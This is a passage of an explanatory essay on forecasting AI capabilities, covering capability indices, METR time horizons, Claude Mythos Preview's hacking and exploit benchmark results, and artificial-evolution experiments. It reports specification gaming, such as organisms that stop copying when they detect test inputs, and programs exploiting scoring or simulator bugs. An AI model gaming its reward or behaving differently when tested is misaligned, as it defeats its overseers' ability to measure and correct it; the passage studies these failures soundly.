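The evidence comes from one researcher, one ability and very small models, and Howe recorded the predictions in a personal public repository rather than with a third party. The previous-token head appeared before the ability in each of three families of public language models, so their checkpoints support the order of events. These checkpoints can't be used to test the timing for different seeds, because developers usually release only one run for each setup.

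### Why a forecaster has to name the ability first

Howe's forecast is a prediction from a mechanism because the warning sign is a part that induction needs, not just a score that rises beforehand. Howe used the same knowledge to work out how to block the ability and where the simple rule was likely to fail. The Apple team says it has no mechanistic account of why its formula fits, so it has less basis for judging where the formula will stop working.

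This approach depends on knowing which ability to look for. Howe had to choose a test for induction, a score that counted as success, a precursor to watch and a way to prevent the ability from forming. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe tried a more general signal, a statistical measure of the network's internals that did not use the correct answers. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training process rather than the approach of the ability.

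The methods based on scores have a similar requirement. Hu and colleagues need questions with answers that a computer can check, Snell and colleagues need examples for fine-tuning, and Ruan and colleagues need weaker models' scores on the target task. A developer worried about a particular ability, such as writing malicious software, could prepare any of these in advance, but not for an ability nobody has thought of. Howe notes that even among abilities already named as dangerous, most have no known precursor, and finding one would require the kind of detailed study that induction heads have received.

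## Capability trends in released models

Hacking is a dangerous ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked in language models since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Even so, Anthropic described a "striking leap" when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This general-purpose model was so much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations.

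To judge how surprising a new model's performance is, one can plot the performance of earlier models by release date, extend the trend, and see how far the new model lies from it. Such plots are the main public evidence about the largest models, because nobody can afford to retrain those models hundreds of times with different seeds.

### How an index combines many benchmarks

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that

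Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where s measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The table applies the formula to three imaginary benchmarks, with s set to 1.

| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Medium benchmark (D = 2) | Hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
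| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Capability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the score on the easy benchmark rises by 15 points at the first step and only 3 at the last. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish them.

A single-number index of model capability can hide a jump in one field. Suppose an index averages scores across 20 fields, and each new model usually gains 2 points in every field. If the next model gains 22 points in one field and 2 in each of the others, the average rises by 3 points instead of 2, a difference that could easily be mistaken for noise. A field that supplies few of the Epoch index's benchmarks has a similarly small effect on its score, though the index is not a plain average.

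The aggregate trend did steepen with Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after a breakpoint as before it, depending on which of three previous models marked the break. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the new model, but the size of the error is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. Anthropic also warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

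### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units of human working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives the calculation in three steps:

1. Record how long human experts take to complete each of many tasks.
2. Estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time a person needs.
3. Find the task length at which that chance is 50%, which is the model's time horizon.

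For example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is four hours at a required success rate of 50%, and one hour at 80%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model spends on them.

In early 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had a long-run doubling time of 196 days, and the estimate did not change when it used a revised set of tasks for the newer models. By November, time horizons were doubling much faster, about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

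Extending the long-run 196-day trend from one hour in March 2025 correctly predicts an increase by November 2026, but only to about nine hours, a third of what METR found. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. A METR progress report (2026) had already described the previous, expanded task set as nearly saturated.

Most of these are software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

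Epoch AI found a similar difference between fields. Progress had accelerated on three measures centered on programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, a doubling time measured on software tasks is a weak basis for forecasting other kinds of ability.

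### Whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to hack

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its program for organizations that use the model to secure software, attributes the model's security skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security testers said the company had not trained the model for security work.

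By Anthropic's account, the ability was emergent in the sense that nobody explicitly trained the model for it. A stricter definition requires that the training data contain nothing relevant, and the ability almost certainly does not meet it. The data included public web pages, and the web has plenty of code and many discussions of security flaws.

Anthropic's explanation makes the ability seem more predictable. If hacking skill follows from coding skill, a forecaster could use Ruan and colleagues' method to estimate a new model's hacking skill from its coding scores, but only once those scores exist.

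Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely in February 2026. The company then saw the leap in security skills when it tested the model.

### How the size of the jump depends on the test

AISI gave Mythos Preview a set of short security exercises, and it succeeded on 73% of those at expert level. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It was the first model to finish the whole simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

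The average number of steps rose by 38% and complete runs rose from zero to three in ten, with both figures calculated from the same attempts. As with long sums, an all-or-nothing metric makes the change look more abrupt. Both figures are useful because someone defending a network cares about an attacker's partial progress as well as complete success.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results from new benchmarks of exploit development, the task of turning a known flaw into a working attack. The table compares the two models on four measures.

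| Measure | Source | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | Anthropic | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps in the network simulation, out of 32 | AISI | 16 | 22 |
| Complete runs of the same simulation, out of 10 | AISI | 0 | 3 |
| Working exploits for 898 known flaws (ExploitGym) | Cheng and colleagues | 15 | 157 |

One of Anthropic's own tests, on flaws in the Firefox browser, produced an even larger gap. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's figures of two successes in several hundred attempts for Opus 4.6 and 181 for Mythos Preview. These successes were not independent. In a formal version of the test with 250 attempts, Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than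 earlier models when Anthropic removed those two.

Opus 4.6 had a low but nonzero success rate at exploit development. Hu and colleagues showed that such low rates can reveal a trend in small models, so testing a series of earlier models with enough attempts might have made the rise predictable. But Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to capture what it could do.

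### Seven months ahead of trend

Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a special version of Epoch AI's index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025.

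Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been expected in about November 2026, but Anthropic released it to its partners in April. The critics' comparison was flawed because some of the benchmarks were close to saturated and some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released.

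Epoch AI calculated the trend after the release, so the seven-month gap is not the error of an actual forecast, though it would be a modest error for a forecast of a new ability. Much of the gap came from benchmarks that researchers published after the release. Someone who drew the same line in March 2026 would have had fewer tests to use, and most of those were too easy.

The evidence was much less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise could have come from more searching rather than better searching, and no unsaturated benchmark could show which.

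Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. According to AISLE, a startup, certain small open models could also detect several of the flaws in Anthropic's showcase. On curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

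A single release can bring a large jump in one skill and an unclear gain in a closely related one. A forecast of "cyber capabilities" that did not separate such skills would be hard to score.

### When the training method changes

Extending a trend assumes that new models will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a case where they did not. The researchers tested whether the way a model answers easy questions reveals how well it would do on harder ones. A language model judge compared pairs of correct answers from different models. The researchers converted its judgments into capability estimates, using models from one half-year to calibrate predictions for the next.

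The method had a mean squared error of 0.26 on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model would equal the average of the earlier ones.

The researchers also tested the method on models from early 2025, when developers introduced the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the capability scale. In the formula for the Epoch index, with s set to 1, a model two units stronger scores 88% where the weaker one scores 50%. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

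Hiding the reasoning text only brought the error down to 3.37, so the unfamiliar look of the answers was only part of the problem. Being far ahead of earlier models also did not seem to be enough to cause a failure, since the judges' errors in the later tests did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best old ones. The same method could therefore predict much stronger models of a familiar kind but fail on a new kind.

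This is one episode with eight models, and the method was also unreliable in some periods without such an obvious change. Even so, it shows that extending a trend across a change in training is risky. A good record in the previous half-year would not have helped anyone foresee the failure.

### Expert forecasts compared with outcomes

Unlike a line fitted to past results, an expert's forecast can account for a coming change in method. But few expert forecasts are both specific enough and old enough to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

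In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. At least one of those medians must be wrong by several years, but neither date will arrive for decades. Asking about the same milestone in different words can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Shorter forecasts are easier to compare with events:

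- **Smart contracts.** Anthropic researchers had tested how much simulated money models could take from faulty smart contracts, which are programs that manage digital funds. The total was doubling every 1.1 months, and they expected this trend to "plateau eventually". Cheng and colleagues found that the doubling time had instead fallen to 0.7 months. The forecast had no date, so it could still come true.
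- **Rival models.** In April 2026 Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, predicted that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. In June, Epoch AI still rated GPT-5.5 well below Mythos Preview at exploit development, which fits the forecast so far. The last date it allows is October 2027.
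- **AI research.** *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events at Anthropic were several months ahead of it.

Unlike the others, Graham's forecast is about how soon competitors will copy an existing ability, which is easier to predict than an ability no model has. When progress differed from expectations, it was faster, as with the 196-day trend in time horizons. These cases are too few to show that experts are usually too cautious.

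### What changes between one release and the next

Even an accurate trend doesn't show its cause, and explanations for Anthropic's recent gains differ. Anthropic credited the bend in its index before Mythos Preview to human research. Its staff told the company that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but Anthropic kept the details secret.

METR assessed Anthropic again in the fall. By Mowshowitz's account, it estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much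 of it had several plausible interpretations.

The two accounts cover periods that only partly overlap, so both could be true. A developer may change many things between two releases, including the number of parameters, the training data, the reinforcement learning, the tools a model can use, and the computation it spends on each answer. A plot of scores against release dates combines the effects of all these changes, so it cannot show whether a jump came from passing a threshold of scale, as in the original idea of an emergent ability, or from a better training method at the same scale.

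Mythos Preview's performance in AISI's network simulation kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved it further. A lower limit would have made the same model look closer to the old trend.

A model's results also depend on the software around it. On ExploitBench, another benchmark of exploit development, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the standard software, but one reached it on two flaws with a proprietary setup.

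A model's scores can change even when its name stays the same. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete a second, industrial simulation. In later tests it succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The article attributes such gains partly to improvements between versions of a model.

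Outside evaluators can control some of these factors, for instance by giving every model the same tools and number of tokens, but they cannot retrain Mythos Preview with less data, fewer parameters or no reinforcement learning. Only Anthropic could run those comparisons, and each would require another expensive training run.

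## Using fitness functions to reproduce behaviour in artificial evolution

Researchers can evolve simulated robots hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which biologists can't do with ants and outside researchers can't do with the training of Claude Mythos Preview. These experiments test whether a selection explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by the score it raised, can also be used to reproduce that behaviour. If a builder rewards an artificial system for whatever nature rewarded, the same behaviour might appear even if the builder doesn't know how it works.

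In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer Daniel Hillis complained that the concept of emergence gives builders no guidance. People like the idea that they could connect enough artificial neurons and wait for the network to think, but they still wouldn't know how to connect the neurons or why the result would work.

Hillis thought that a little understanding could achieve a lot, and gave simulated evolution as an example. In one simulation, computer programs that sorted numbers more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive and reproduce. After tens of thousands of generations, the population contained very efficient sorting programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and would have had little idea what to fix if the simulation had failed.

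Natural selection can also explain some biological quantities precisely. People who inherit the sickle-cell gene from both parents are likely to die without having children, while those who inherit it from one parent are resistant to malaria. In parts of West Africa, 40% of people carry the gene. Suppose 100 newborns include 64 without the gene, 32 with one copy and four with two. If malaria kills a quarter of the 64 and sickle-cell disease kills all four, 80 survive, and 32 of them (40%) carry the gene. The sickle-cell version makes up 20% of all copies of the gene both before and after these deaths, so it neither spreads nor disappears. This matches the survival advantage of about 25% that Hillis cites. But the same reasoning doesn't explain why people have not evolved a harmless gene that protects against malaria.

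### How artificial evolution works

A fitness function, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define it, is a measure of which individuals to prefer, and it reflects what the researcher wants to evolve. For a walking robot, it might be the distance the robot covers before it falls. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe the usual procedure for robots:

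1. Create a population of robots, each with a random list of numbers as its genome. The numbers set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network, which converts sensor readings into wheel speeds.
2. Let each robot act, and score it with the fitness function.
3. Copy the genomes of the robots with the highest scores, often combining parts from two parents.
4. Make a few random changes to the copies and use them for the next generation.
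5. Repeat from step 2, often for hundreds of generations.

In artificial evolution, the researcher writes the fitness function that scores behaviour but does not program the behaviour itself. Language model training works the same way, except that an algorithm calculates how to adjust each parameter instead of trying random changes.

### A rule that predicts when robots share food

Altruism is a puzzle for selection explanations, because an animal that gives food away has less for itself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that helping can still spread if those who benefit are likely to carry the same genes. The condition is

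r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success. The relatedness r measures how much more genetically similar the two are than random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins.

Suppose a robot can keep a food item worth 1 point or give it to the rest of its group, who then share 4 points.

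| Relatedness (r) | r × b | r × b − c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Sharing dies out |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Chance decides |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Sharing spreads |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Sharing spreads |

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule in simulation. Groups of eight small wheeled robots had 60 seconds to push food items to a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connections, and one of its outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. A robot's score was the value of the food it kept plus its portion of what others shared, so it gained nothing directly from sharing.

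The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, 42 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and then a groupmate give two identical robots, so relatedness is about 0.75. The researchers evolved 20 populations under each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios. Each population contained 1,600 robots and evolved for 500 generations.

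The robots began with random networks and shared about half of the food they collected. By the end, they shared nearly all of it where r was greater than c/b, and almost none where r was smaller. Where r equaled c/b, the robots still shared about half on average, but the amount varied between populations more than ten times as much as elsewhere, as would be expected if selection favored neither choice and sharing drifted at random.

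This impressive quantitative prediction held even though the robots broke some of the rule's assumptions. For instance, biologists usually assume that each mutation has a small effect, but in over 40% of tests a single medium-sized mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25%.

The costs and benefits were unusually simple, though. Waibel and colleagues set both, and a gift was worth the same whatever the other robots did. In nature, the benefit often depends on how many others cooperate, which makes it hard to measure. The rule also predicted only whether the robots would share, not how they would find food, and the researchers had built in the option to share.

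Other simulated robots have behaved in a similar way. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots that worked in pairs and had no memory. They helped often when paired with their own clones, but very little in all ten runs with unrelated partners. As a control, the researchers made the partner invisible, so that a robot could help only by accident. Robots with unrelated partners they could see helped even less than robots in the control, so they were actively avoiding helping.

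### The same score with different signals

Even when selection favors communication, several signals might work equally well at first. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave robots a blue light and evolved them in colonies of ten. The arena contained food and poison, which both glowed red and looked the same from a distance. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Producing blue light carried no penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

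Colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. They evolved 20 populations under each of the four combinations, plus another 20 under each with the lights disabled as controls. Working lights improved performance in three of the four combinations.

The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals, which did worse with working lights than without them. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations other robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots flashed at random at first, and that most of the light came from around the food because robots gathered there. Approaching blue light would have been a good strategy, so robots could then benefit from lighting up elsewhere to draw competitors away.

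Hamilton's rule explains why clones were more likely to signal honestly, but not which signal they would use. When the researchers selected whole colonies of clones, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food. In the other eight, robots tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Populations that signaled food scored higher on average, at about 260 against 197. Even so, no population switched during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response to the signal, would have disrupted communication and lowered its colony's score.

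In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied competing robots that accidentally gave away the location of food. According to National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, once the robots crowded around the food, their lights marked it. By the 50th generation, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than elsewhere.

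But the robots never completely stopped giving away information. As the lights became a poorer guide to the food, other robots were less attracted to them, so hiding the food brought less benefit. Selection for hiding weakened until mutations could maintain a mixture of behaviours. Someone who reasoned only that hiding food is beneficial would have predicted the direction of change but not where it stopped.

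### Rewards for intermediate steps

These robots could improve their scores through small changes to a simple network. A more complicated ability may not raise the score at all until many parts are in place. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied this problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* using Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The original program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs that evolved to perform certain logical operations received more processing time, so they copied themselves faster.

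The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks the positions where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. As a reward, a program that performed EQU had its allotted processing time multiplied by 32, while each of the eight simpler operations multiplied it by between 2 and 16. The researchers then removed some of these rewards.

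| Operations with a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs: about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned a reward. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs with 50 instructions, so random search could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The simpler operations helped by supplying instructions that EQU could reuse. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 instructions to do so, 22 of which were also used for simpler operations.

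No particular intermediate step was essential. The researchers tried all 36 ways of leaving out the reward for one or two simpler operations, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. The difference between 34% and 46% could be due to chance. Progress also didn't have to be steady. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on the mutation just before it, which had reduced fitness.

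Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by choosing an ability that could build on useful simpler ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this. That defends the theory well, but it means that someone trying to evolve an ability has to know which simpler abilities to reward, or create an environment that already rewards them. Even with all nine rewards, 27 of the 50 populations failed to evolve EQU. Only the random seed differed between them, so someone who knew every rule of the experiment could have given only a probability of success.

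### When the score leads away from the goal

Intermediate rewards can also be misleading. Suppose a robot in a maze scores more points the closer it finishes to the exit. A robot that stops in a dead end one meter from the exit then scores better than one that only gets partway down a long corridor that leads away from the exit before turning back toward it. Selection removes the robots that enter the corridor, and the population fills with robots that drive into the dead end.

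Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this problem deception. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the exit and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. Robots that reach a new part of the maze do well, so the population gradually explores all of it. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed selection for the goal in mazes and on a walking task for a two-legged robot.

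Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where users breed images by choosing which ones will be parents. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was breeding from an image that looked like an alien's face when the eyes moved down and began to resemble wheels. After a few more choices, the image was recognizably a car. Anyone who had scored the early images by their resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face.

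In the maze experiment, rewarding the behaviour directly worked worse than novelty search, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reproduce a behaviour by rewarding it. But novelty search also requires knowledge of the task, because the researcher has to decide which differences count as new. In a maze, the robot's location is a sensible choice. If every new pattern of wheel movements counted, a population could keep earning rewards by driving into the same wall in different ways.

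### High scores without the intended behaviour

A population can also reach a high score without doing what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues asked specialists in artificial evolution for anecdotes about surprising results and published 32, selected from 90 submissions. The table shows five of them.

| Intended behaviour | Basis of the score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Moving across the ground | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
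| Jumping | Height reached by the part that started lowest | Bodies on a long pole that toppled and swung the foot into the air |
| Sorting numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Stopping a landing aircraft gently | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | Braking so violent that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero force |
| Learning which objects are poisonous | Eating food and refusing poison | Networks that ate every second object, because food and poison always alternated |

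The researcher had first scored jumping by the height of the creature's center of gravity, but changed the score after some runs produced tall towers that did not move at all.

In another case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

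These anecdotes can't show how often such failures happen, because the editors chose striking ones. They think a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. They also say experienced researchers develop better intuitions about this gap, so these failures are not completely unpredictable. In several cases, researchers repaired the score or the simulator and then got the behaviour they wanted.

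Some behaviours are hard to score. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, discuss a failed attempt in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated fish. The researchers couldn't write a formula that defined schooling, and argued that finding one can be at least as hard as designing the fish's control system by hand. In a more promising experiment, simulated prey evolved coordinated movement in a world with a predator. The builder needed to know what threatened the prey, but didn't need a way to measure schooling.

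### Whether evolution shows that intelligence can be built

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, which suggests that engineers might also be able to produce intelligence without understanding it. David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have used human evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution is evidence that the problem is not too hard for engineers, whatever method they use. In the second, engineers could repeat the evolutionary process on a fast enough computer.

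Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in living animals at about 10^25, and a very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need 10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second. Their range is 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron simulation is. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform about 10^16.

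Engineers could probably evolve intelligence with much less computation than nature used, because natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and much of its effect is on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. A fitness function that scored reasoning directly would be more efficient. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such efficiencies would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, and they doubted that the reduction would be large enough to make the attempt feasible.

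AI developers have since made progress by a different route. Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 operations in total, whereas a computer running at even 10^31 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^38 in a year. However, PaLM learned from text people had written, so its training used the products of human intelligence without having to repeat the evolution of that intelligence.

Both versions of the argument also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own existence may be misleading evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone able to ask how hard it was would live on one of those planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

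Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly sampled from all observers of some relevant kind. Every evolved observer has intelligent life in its own past, however rare that is, so our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Our existence is then overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, although some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

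Someone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption can look at abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants are also very intelligent. These cases suggest that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal wasn't extraordinarily hard. They provide much less evidence about how hard it was to evolve a nervous system, or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

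The timing of human evolution is also evidence against intelligence requiring hundreds of extremely unlikely steps, but not against it requiring a few. If intelligence required many steps that were each unlikely to happen in the available time, then on the planets where it evolved at all, it would usually evolve near the end of the habitable period. Earth may remain habitable for about 1.1 billion more years. With seven such steps, intelligence would evolve as early as it did on Earth on only 21% of those planets.

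Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that some feasible process can produce intelligence, and an engineer would still have to work out the conditions that process needs.

### What a builder needs besides the score

Hillis compared building an intelligent machine to brewing beer. A brewer doesn't need to know exactly how yeast turns starch into alcohol, but does need the right ingredients, temperature and container. In artificial evolution, a builder who knows how to score the target behaviour also needs to know which intermediate steps to reward, what body and environment to provide, where to start, and how much computation the process will take.

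Floreano and Keller describe an experiment that shows why the body matters. Round robots evolved to drive through a looping maze without hitting the walls. The fitness score did not specify a direction, but the best robots all drove with the same side in front, the one with six distance sensors instead of two. They also settled at about half their maximum speed, because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots detected walls too late. A forecaster would have needed the sensors' specifications as well as the score to predict either result.

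An individual's environment includes other individuals. Channon and Damper describe a simulated world from 1987 with two farms whose productive seasons alternated. Some of the evolved programs became farmers, which stayed at one farm, and others became nomads, which travelled between the farms and arrived at each in its summer. The experimenters had not specified either behaviour. When they separated the two groups, the farmers could survive alone but the nomads could not, because farms became less productive if nobody harvested them between the nomads' visits.

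Populations that behave identically can also respond differently to the same change in the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the experimenters then increased the penalty for releasing it, most populations soon stopped, but some continued, even when the experimenters repeated this second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, so most mutations that removed one would also have damaged the other. The experimenters could not have predicted the difference from behaviour alone, but they could have found the overlap by examining the genomes before increasing the penalty.

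Computation limits how many variants a builder can try. In the test of Hamilton's rule, each of the 200 groups in a population had ten one-minute trials per generation. With one real arena, a single population would have needed almost two years of continuous trials for 500 generations, and all 500 populations would have needed about 950 years. Waibel and colleagues therefore used a simulator, after earlier work had shown that robots with evolved genomes behaved similarly in the real world. A less accurate simulator might have needed less computation, but evolution can exploit a simulator's errors, as it did with the aircraft that stopped with zero recorded force.

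## What a language model's training objective predicts about its behaviour

In artificial evolution, the fitness function could be used to predict whether robots would share food, but not which signals they would use. A language model's training objective plays the same role as a fitness function, so language models provide a second set of cases. They are scored on next-token prediction in pre-training and by a reward in reinforcement learning.

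### How training differs from natural selection

Evolution selects among many random variants, whereas gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how to adjust every parameter of a single model. Gradient descent also uses more information. A simulated robot may get one score for a minute of driving, but a language model in pre-training is given the right answer for every token it tries to predict.

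Reinforcement learning is more like evolution, because the model produces several answers to a question and the algorithm favours the ones that score well. But the algorithm adjusts the same model to make similar answers more likely, rather than replacing it with mutated copies.

### Pope's case against reasoning from evolution

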